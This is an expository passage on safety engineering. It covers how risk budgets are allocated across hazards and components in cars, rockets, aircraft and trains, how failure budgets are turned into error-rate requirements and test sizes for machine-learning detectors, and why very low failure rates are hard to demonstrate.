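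Engineers can also divide a failure budget by how difficult or costly each component is to improve. Suppose a car fails if either its camera or its brakes fail, and halving the failure rate always costs €9 million for the camera and €1 million for the brakes. The cheapest split is proportional to those costs, so the camera gets 90% of the failure budget and the brakes 10%. Compared with equal shares, this saves about €7.6 million on the camera and adds about €2.3 million for the brakes. Learned components would often get large shares under this method, since their last few errors tend to be expensive to remove.

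When a system target is split by severity, worse outcomes get stricter limits. In aviation, a major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. If two hazards are allowed the same expected number of deaths, but one kills ten people each time and the other kills one, the first must be ten times rarer.

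The system target requires only that the contributions add up to no more than the limit, and many splits satisfy this. A formula can pick one only if someone first decides what to minimise, such as cost or the worst risk to any group. For example, the cheapest split might allow more collisions with children than with adults if children are harder to detect. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) use this case in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* to show that allocation involves ethical choices. They think the public would hardly accept a car whose permitted deaths were all of children, even if the total were far below that for human drivers.

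### The Quantitative Risk Norm

The Quantitative Risk Norm is a method for allocating an automated car's risk budget without first listing every dangerous situation. Warg and colleagues developed it because such a list would be practically endless, and because the car's own decisions affect which situations it encounters. For example, an automated car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down beforehand, whereas the driver of an ordinary car may discover the fault only when braking hard for a pedestrian.

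The method starts with consequence classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It can also include classes for events that hurt nobody, such as forcing another driver to brake hard. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types that don't overlap. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h, and another might be such a collision at 10 to 70 km/h. Each type gets a maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the car.

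An incident type can contribute to several classes. For every class, the contributions from all types must add up to less than that class's limit. The figures in this invented example are events per 100 million hours.

| Incident type | Allowed incidents | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Pedestrian hit at 10 to 70 km/h | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
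| All other types | – | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **94** | **45** | **9** |
| **Limit** | | **100** | **40** | **10** |

The car is within its limits for light injuries and deaths but over the limit for moderate injuries. Engineers could correct this by cutting slow collisions from 100 to 80, or faster ones from 20 to 9. The second option would also reduce deaths from 9 to about 6, but might be harder to achieve. The method shows which splits are allowed, and the engineers choose among them.

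Sorting incidents this way ensures that none is missing from the list, but it doesn't show what fraction of incidents of each type lead to an injury. Warg and colleagues expect to get those fractions from accident data. They also find some incidents hard to define, such as a crash between two other vehicles that the automated car provoked. They acknowledge that openly stating how many people a car may kill per hour will be controversial, but argue that existing standards contain similar allowances in a less visible form.

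Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply the norm to pedestrians. They draw on Swedish accident data to set limits that range from one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours to one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours. They then divide the average time between pedestrians by the required time between impacts to get the allowed chance of an impact each time a pedestrian appears.

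They assume that a pedestrian appears once in 1,000 hours on a 50 km/h urban road and once in 10 million hours on a 100 km/h highway. For impacts above 40 km/h, this gives

- urban road: 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million
- highway: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100

The same car may therefore be 10,000 times as likely to hit a pedestrian who appears on the highway as one who appears on the other road. The risk per hour of driving is the same on both roads, but someone who has to walk along the highway after a breakdown faces a much higher risk. A limit per driving hour may therefore need a separate limit on individual risk.

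Krook and colleagues also address the problem that each part may meet its own requirement while the car still hits someone, because the requirements don't fit together. For example, a car might pass too close to a person at the roadside, a mistake that becomes apparent only if the person steps out. Krook and colleagues prove mathematically that the car avoids a collision as long as every part meets its specification. Engineers can then give each part a rate at which it may violate its specification, and keep the sum of these rates within the limit for the car.

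### Adjusting the budget while driving

In the later runtime form of the norm, the car checks its risk against the limits as it drives. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the car's driving decisions that change with its current abilities, the conditions outside and statistics on how other road users behave. If the estimated frequency of injuries or deaths is too high, the car has to drive more cautiously.

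In the simulated case, a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows close behind the car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. According to an accompanying poster, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, the car can brake harder when nobody is behind it, so it can also travel faster and still meet the norm. A fixed budget would have to assume that a vehicle is either always or never following.

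The approach makes better use of the budget, but it relies on the car's estimate of its own abilities. If a learned component fails to detect that fog has degraded its vision, that single failure may cause the car both to miss a pedestrian and to calculate wrongly that its speed is safe.

### Regrouping the US launch limits

The change in American launch rules from three limits to one shows how much the grouping of hazards can matter. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, sets these limits in expected casualties, the average number of people among the public killed or seriously injured per launch.

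In 2000 the FAA proposed a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for the total risk from debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves that break windows. Launch companies objected that debris alone could use up the whole allowance on routes over Africa or Europe. In *Licensing and Safety Requirements for Launch* (2002), the agency instead proposed a limit of 30 per million for each hazard, which it later adopted. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the separate limits with a single limit of 100 per million for the total. Three invented launches show the effect, with risks given in the same units.

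| Debris | Toxic gas | Blast | Total | Limit of 30 in total | Limit of 30 each | Limit of 100 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | passes | passes | passes |
| 28 | 28 | 28 | 84 | fails | passes | passes |
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 | fails | fails | passes |

Under the three separate limits, the launch with a total of 70 fails while the more dangerous one with 84 passes. Every launch that meets the three limits also meets the single limit, but some launches meet only the single limit. *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* puts the risk of a real SpaceX launch at 86 in a million after visitors and press were evacuated from the launch site. That was too high for the FAA's rule at the time but within the Air Force's limit of 100 for the three hazards combined.

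In 2002, the FAA kept the hazards separate partly because adding their results would combine assumptions that can't all be true at once. Analysts who lacked data on where people were assumed the worst for each hazard, placing everyone indoors near windows for blast waves but at least some people outdoors for toxic gas. Casualty counts also weren't comparable across hazards, because debris kills a larger share of the people it injures than toxic gas does.

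The agency also considered separate limits for the area around the launch site and for places farther along the route. It rejected them because a rocket could meet the limit over each populated region and still have a high total risk, so separate limits would "mask the true risk of the whole mission".

By 2016 the Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the stricter figure, and both it and NASA had moved to a combined limit of 100 in a million. Nobody who commented on the FAA's proposal opposed adding the hazards together. The remaining dispute was over rounding. The FAA expressed the new limit to one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million also passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that this raised the limit by 50% in practice.

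The FAA replied that risk estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 100 from 149. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on one later launch. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust the second digit of an estimate, but a weaker reason for letting the limit rise, since the FAA could have rounded the limit down.

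A limit per launch also doesn't control the total harm from many launches. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current text of the regulation, keeps the collective limit of 100 in a million per launch, with a separate limit of 1 in a million for any one person. If every launch were at the collective limit, the expected number of casualties per year would be 0.01 for 100 launches and 1 for 10,000. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030.

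The FAA also used to have a yearly cap for aircraft. Head explains that no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months could cross the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. That gave 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. The agency removed the cap in June 2026 but still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous parts of the zones. A limit shared among AI developers would raise the same question of how many models and companies it covers.

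### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Engineers can divide a risk target among hazards and channels, but most safety standards set numerical failure targets only for random hardware faults. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). In the illustrative car, a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.1 conflicts per hour gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which falls in SIL 3, the second-strictest level. For software, the level determines which development and testing measures engineers should use, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains.

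ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), graded A to D. Engineers assign them by rating how severe the harm from a hazardous event could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Level D requires that random hardware failures violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours and that software follow stricter development methods. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 doesn't quantify how much each measure reduces risk, whereas IEC 61508 requires engineers to specify the risk reduction they need.

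*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that aviation's numerical targets apply to failure conditions classed as major or worse. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives much the same reason as IEC 61508 for leaving software without a number. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes DO-178C alongside an American military standard, which adds that the probability of a software function failing can't be determined from past data.

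Warg and colleagues see a gap in ISO 26262, which lets engineers divide a level A safety goal among thousands of software elements, each of which also gets level A. If each element failed once in 10 million hours, and any one failure violated the goal, 1,000 elements would together violate it once in 10,000 hours. The standard implicitly assumes simpler designs. Numerical budgets would expose the problem, because the elements' contributions would have to total no more than the failure rate allowed for the goal.

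With numerical failure rates, engineers can also take credit for modest backups. Each of the car's two channels could have 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, a rate too high even for SIL 1, and the pair would still meet the SIL 3 figure if their failures were independent. Warg and colleagues would let engineers combine such parts by ordinary arithmetic, with one budget covering hardware faults, design faults and the limits of sensors.

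### Which treatment suits a learned component

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned component should take part of the budget for random failures, because a model fitted to data will give some wrong answers even if its developers do everything well. For conventional software, the standards assume that careful development makes systematic failures rare enough to neglect. A learned component's remaining errors are too common for that assumption, so a fault tree that omits them understates the risk.

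Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measurement. Suppose the measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for the left group and 10 for the right. With the boundary at 5, the chance of misclassifying an object from either group is about 3 in 10 million. If a small training sample puts the boundary at 4.5, the chance for the left group rises to about 3 in a million. These chances can be calculated because the example assumes that the true distribution is known. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason, and a developer of a pedestrian detector has no formula for the true distribution.

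*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) rejects the use of hardware reliability methods for AI. Khlaaf argues that treating systematic failures as random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause them. Reliable parts can also combine into a dangerous system. Khlaaf recommends defining the conditions in which the system may operate and assessing the hazards of the whole system under those conditions.

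*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make a system harder to understand, predict and test. Braband and Schäbe reply that the recommendation is meant for AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system while it runs. They see a model that performs the control function itself as a different case, in which statistical predictability could be enough.

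*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* suggests a compromise that keeps the integrity levels and adds AI-specific measures for each one. The new measures should be as effective as the established ones for ordinary software at the same level. But the standards provide no way to measure effectiveness, so this would be hard to check.

The two sides disagree less about probability than it may appear. Khlaaf's example risk assessment gives biased output from a language model a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf accepts such figures for the hazards of a whole system but objects to deriving the system's safety from the reliability of its parts. Warg and colleagues would keep the development measures in ISO 26262 as evidence alongside their numbers.

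The case for setting a numerical failure rate is stronger when a learned component does a narrow task in known conditions, such as detecting pedestrians for a car that drives only on certain roads. The component will make errors, and engineers need to know the error rate to decide whether a second channel is necessary. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its uses or predict its inputs. Even with a number for the pedestrian detector, engineers would need to look for scenes that it always gets wrong and correct those errors.

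## From a failure budget to a requirement on a trained model

Engineers usually state a failure budget per hour, per flight or per encounter, but developers measure a trained model's errors per image. To convert a budget into a limit on those errors, engineers need to know how many images the system gets before it has to act, and how many errors it can tolerate among them. They also need to know whether errors tend to occur together, which can change the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

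### A budget for missed runway signs

Pai works through the conversion for an aircraft braking aid that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. When the system confirms one, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots also watch for signs, so the warning mainly helps if they are distracted.

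Because the pilots provide the main protection, the safety assessment classes a faulty warning as minor, meaning it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases workload. Regulators allow a minor failure up to once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier study of the same system used a fault tree to divide this limit and gave the learned component a budget of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

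At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the system has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign. It has to work from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds that the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking as hard as it can, which leaves 19 metres for finding the sign. The system uses twelve images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, consecutive or not.

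### From one sign in 5,000 to one image in ten

The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The formula gives these results:

| Images missed | Chance of missing the sign | Multiple of the budget |
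|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 15% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 |

A strict limit on missed signs can allow a loose limit on missed images, because missing one image does no harm. If the network misses one image in ten, the chance that it misses seven particular images is 1 in 10 million. There are 792 ways to pick seven images out of twelve, so the chance of missing at least seven of the twelve is still below 1 in 10,000.

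The highest miss rate that meets the budget is about 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, so the network has to detect the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one. Machine-learning developers routinely measure this detection rate, which they call recall.

The limit depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, a system that needed five detections could tolerate a miss rate of about 17% per image, and one that needed seven could tolerate about 8%. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for the system to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

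Pai also limits misses to 18.7% of the twelve images, the expected share plus one standard deviation. If this limit applies to every set of twelve, it is much stricter than the confirmation rule, because three misses exceed it. A network with an independent 10% chance of missing each image would break the limit in about 11% of encounters, even though it would be well within the budget for missed signs.

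### How many test images

A test can only estimate the network's true miss rate. To decide how many images the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of n independent samples differs from the true average by more than a tolerance ε:

P(difference > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the highest acceptable value of this chance, the number of samples must be at least

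n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%. These values require 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 11.2%. The 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the test result is misleading, not the chance of missing a sign.

The margin largely determines how many samples the test needs. If the requirement were 11% instead of 10%, the tolerance would shrink to 0.007 and the test would need about 77,600 samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai suggests a normal approximation instead, which would need only about 6,800 samples for a miss rate near 10%.

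Both calculations assume independent samples, but twelve images of one sign taken within 1.2 seconds are not independent. The developer therefore needs images from about 26,393 separate encounters with signs, which is much harder than collecting 26,393 images.

### Signs that the network always misses

The same problem affects the 10% requirement itself. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 1,000 the sun is directly behind the sign and the network misses it in every image. In all other encounters, it misses 10% of images independently. Then

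- images missed: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 10.09%
- signs missed: 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005 = 0.105%

The miss rate per image has hardly changed, but the system now misses about one sign in 950, five times its budget. The recommended test wouldn't reveal this. In 26,393 images from separate encounters, the difficult signs would add about 24 misses to an expected 2,639, and chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 49.

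Less extreme differences between signs can also exceed the budget. If the network misses 5% of images for half the signs and 15% for the other half, its average miss rate is exactly 10%, but the chance of missing a sign is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1.7 times the budget. Some variation of this kind is likely because some signs are bound to be dirtier or more faded than others.

A limit that made no assumption about independence would have to allow for the worst possible clustering, in which the network makes exactly seven misses for each sign that the system overlooks and no others. To stay within the budget, the network could then miss no more than

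7 × 0.0002 ÷ 12 = 0.012% of images

This is about one image in 8,600 instead of one in eight, so assuming independence relaxes the requirement by a factor of about 1,000.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent. One defence is that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random errors describe a tolerable worst case. The low-sun example contradicts this, because that network stays under the 12.4% per-image limit and still breaks the budget.

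Pai's other defence is better. The formula only defines the requirements, and developers have to verify them with real image sequences, in which misses do cluster. The requirements still include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs. If the developer recorded all twelve images in each of the 26,393 encounters and counted missed signs, the network with the low-sun problem would miss about 28, while the budget allows about five.

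The limit per image is therefore a design aid and cannot replace a test of whole encounters. A network can meet the limit and still miss too many signs, or exceed it and still be adequate. For example, if a network always missed the sign in the first four images, because the sign was still too small, and detected it in the other eight, it would fail on 33% of images but never miss a sign completely.

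### Linking crashes to missed frames

Car developers face the same gap between limits for the vehicle and scores for the model. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier template for safety arguments. The template gives two sample claims, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. It doesn't explain how the second figure affects the first.

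Their own method starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among dangerous situations. For each situation, engineers multiply three probabilities: that the situation arises, that the detector makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that those errors lead to a crash. They split the second probability by conditions that make errors more likely, such as rain or crowded scenes.

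In the worked case, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Ten times a second, a detector searches for vehicles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A simulation showed that losing track of the stopped car for about half a second, or five frames, could interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. For that to happen, the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times in an approach of up to 55 frames.

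Salay and colleagues tested the detector on frames from a public dataset and replaced each measured miss rate with the upper end of its 99% confidence interval.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but account for nearly 90% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. Their share is so high because the test set had only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide confidence interval. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the calculated total risk would be about nine times lower. Developers can therefore use the method to find where more test data would help most.

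The final figure for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit amounts to about one crash in 126 hours of driving. Salay and colleagues deliberately made the estimate high by assuming that a stopped car is waiting at every intersection and that every dangerous sequence of misses ends in a crash. Even so, the result falls far short of a target such as one death in 10 million hours.

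It also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues suggest a different formula for each cause of error. Rain may disturb each frame separately, but a highly reflective car stays reflective throughout the approach.

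### Counting only the errors that matter

The miss rate in this case differs from standard scores for object detectors because it counts only failures to detect the car directly ahead, not errors about parked cars or distant cyclists. Two detectors with the same general accuracy could therefore have very different miss rates.

*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) similarly criticises two common scores in railway research. Intersection over union measures how closely the box that a detector draws around an object matches the correct one. It treats mismatches in all directions alike, although some matter more for safety. Mean average precision summarises a detector's performance on single images, but a train approaching an obstacle captures a long sequence of them. Trains also need about five times the braking distance of road vehicles, so early detection matters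 more. A human can see a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres by day but at less than 60 metres at night.

The choice of metric starts with how the requirement is worded. Hawkins and colleagues turn the need to locate pedestrians at a crossing into a rule that the detector's box must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. For a model that screens X-rays for cancer, they suggest limits on correct and false alarms that reflect how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the result. Developers can test both kinds of requirement, but somebody still has to show how a 10% limit on box size relates to the number of people hit.

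### Six channels on a freight train

Engineers can also meet a strict budget by combining several detectors. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) design obstacle detection for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. They set the limit at 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which corresponds to the second-strictest level in the safety standards. They argue that this limit is justified because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

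Their basic module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so both miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time if their misses are independent. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, one module would have 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but its formula gives the higher figure. Both figures are far over the limit.

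They therefore combine three modules and brake the train whenever the modules disagree. An obstacle goes undetected only if all three miss it:

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit, whereas two modules would have been at twice the limit. The drawback is that the train also brakes whenever a single module raises a false alarm.

The result depends on independence even more than the sign detector's does. If all six channels miss one obstacle in 800,000 for the same reason, those misses alone use up the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect fog or snow and stop the train. For other shared causes, they propose identifying the pixels that led each channel to its decision and testing statistically whether the sets from two channels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network.

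This test could reveal that two channels rely on the same features, but passing it is much weaker evidence that they never fail together. Two channels might look at different parts of an image and both overlook a fallen tree covered in snow. A statistical test that finds no relationship in a sample of ordinary obstacles also provides little evidence against a shared failure that affects one in 800,000.

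### Weighting errors by the expected inputs

To reflect the inputs that a model will meet in use, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the operational profile into the calculation. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, then estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell and how often the model is wrong there. The overall error rate is

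λ = Σ (probability of cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

Each cell has to be small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer. To choose the size, Dong and colleagues measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that. They estimate the error rate in a cell by generating many slightly altered inputs and counting the model's mistakes.

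In one demonstration, Dong and colleagues take a model that sorts points in a square into two classes and divide the square into 62,500 cells. The model gets 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. Its average error rate across the cells is 0.30% if all cells count equally and 0.49% if each cell is weighted by how often points fall in it. The weighted figure is higher because the model makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points are.

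Photographs have far too many possible pixel values for this, so the method compresses each one into a few numbers that describe its main features and tests only a sample of cells. It can still reveal trade-offs that a single accuracy score would hide. For instance, training a model on images altered to fool it makes it more robust to small changes, but for a traffic-sign detector on a small ground robot, this cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make the detector less reliable overall.

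The main case study starts from the hazards of a whole system, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. A team asks, for each data flow, what would happen if a value arrived late, was wrong or didn't arrive at all. If the vehicle misclassifies an object, it may navigate erratically, come too close to a pipeline and hit it. A fault tree then connects the misclassification rate to the chance that the vehicle fails to keep a safe distance.

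But the tree has no target number at the top. Dong and colleagues would base the target on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but note that the necessary records may not exist. They can therefore estimate how often the classifier is wrong but can't tell whether that is good enough. They urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting the data, which would also help anyone applying GAMAB or positive risk balance to such a vehicle.

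Many cells contain no labelled example, and for these the method estimates error by taking the model's most common answer as correct. If the model consistently mistakes one kind of object for another in such a cell, the calculation counts those errors as correct answers. Dong and colleagues recognise this and suggest paying people to label more cells. The operational profile also improves only the estimate of the average error rate, so engineers still need a separate estimate of how errors cluster within an encounter.

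### Mislabelled images and use outside the intended conditions

Test results can also be misleading because some labels are wrong or because people use the system where nobody tested it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) subtracts an allowance for each problem from the budget. In its example, a car has to recognise stop signs in Germany. The recognition component may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the developer has to show this with 99.99% confidence. If the test has 100,000 images of stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149. A model with a true miss rate of 0.2% would miss 200 on average, but the limit is lower because the developer has to show the result with such high confidence.

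The table shows how the limit on the miss rate in testing changes as the calculation includes more factors. Each row keeps the factors from the rows above it.

| Factor | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| Warnings when the model is unsure | 0.21% |
| A location check | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 0.15% |

Experts estimate that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions, for instance after the car has crossed into France. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails in these cases. The warnings and the location check reduce the number of failures that count against the budget. In a test, the warnings caught 85 of about 200 misses, but the calculation uses a catch rate of 30% to allow for chance. The location check uses GPS to detect that the car has left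 Germany.

Wrong labels take up 0.1 percentage points, half the original budget. The calculation assumes that every wrong label hides a miss. On this assumption, a developer with these test images could never demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1% or lower, however good the model was. Labelling errors alone reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. Labelling errors of 0.1% would barely affect Pai's limit of 10% per image.

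### Combining a target with ALARP

In their safety argument, Kläs and colleagues require the developer to satisfy ALARP as well as meet a numerical target based on MEM or positive risk balance.

Both criteria are needed because a model can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the target is a miss rate of 0.2% and the best affordable model misses 0.5% of stop signs. The developer may have done everything practicable, but the model is still not good enough to use. Now suppose the model misses 0.15%, and another €20,000 of training images would reduce this to 0.1%. The model already meets the target, but ALARP may still require the developer to buy the images.

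A lenient target makes ALARP more important. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning against operator errors. People have long accepted the risk of these errors without any warning, so even an unreliable warning is an improvement, and the target can be lenient. Without ALARP, the developer would have little reason to improve the warning.

The two criteria also need different evidence. Careful design, choice of training data and analysis of errors help to show that the developer has reduced risk as far as practicable, but they don't measure the failure rate. To estimate that, the developer needs to test the model on data that wasn't used in training and gather evidence about how people use the system. Using both criteria partly solves the problem that ALARP alone gives developers of trained models no clear place to stop. The target sets a minimum standard, and once the model meets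 it, the developer can stop when further training would bring too little improvement to justify the cost, although someone still has to judge when that is.

### What the standards ask for

Aviation regulators seem likely to require a link between safety targets and model metrics, but they had not specified one by 2025. EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning proposes such a link but, according to Pai, doesn't explain how to derive a model's requirements from a failure budget, which metrics to choose or what values would be acceptable. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has drawn on parts of Pai's work for a standard on machine learning. The committee had not published the standard when Pai's paper appeared in 2025.

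Kläs and colleagues reported in 2022 that the drafters of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, were considering structured safety arguments for learned components. In these arguments, the developer states a claim, such as a maximum miss rate, and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. This format lets a reviewer see the assumption of independent errors, but it doesn't determine what the maximum miss rate should be.

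Gleirscher and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle. EN 50129, the European railway standard for safety-related signalling electronics, lets engineers count redundant channels as protection only against random hardware faults. Their six-channel design uses redundancy against errors that remain after training, so it couldn't gain approval under the European railway standards alone. They recommend ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows engineers to count such errors. But that standard sets no numerical failure limits, so the freight train's limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour had to come from separate railway research.

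## Whether very low failure rates can be demonstrated

The freight train's limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour allows one miss in about 1,100 years of continuous running. No developer can test a train for that long before selling it, and aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times stricter. Critics conclude that such targets mean little, because a system that meets the target and one that misses it by a wide margin would usually both get through testing without a failure. Defenders keep the targets and look for other kinds of evidence.

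### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out any rate above a limit. For 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit must have only a 5% chance of getting through the test:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

This is the rule of three. It works equally well for miles or demands.

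| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are minimum figures. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs 4.7 ÷ λ hours in total, or 6.3 ÷ λ if it fails twice. Even a system ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 ÷ λ hours.

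Showing that a system misses its target takes far less time than showing that it meets it. A system that meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first 10,000 hours, so a failure that early is strong evidence that the system misses the target. The target is therefore useful for identifying bad systems even when nobody can confirm in advance that a system meets it.

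### The limits papers of 1993

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system that is allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies ran side by side at that failure rate, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging data could demonstrate a very low failure rate with less testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one of them, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

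Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

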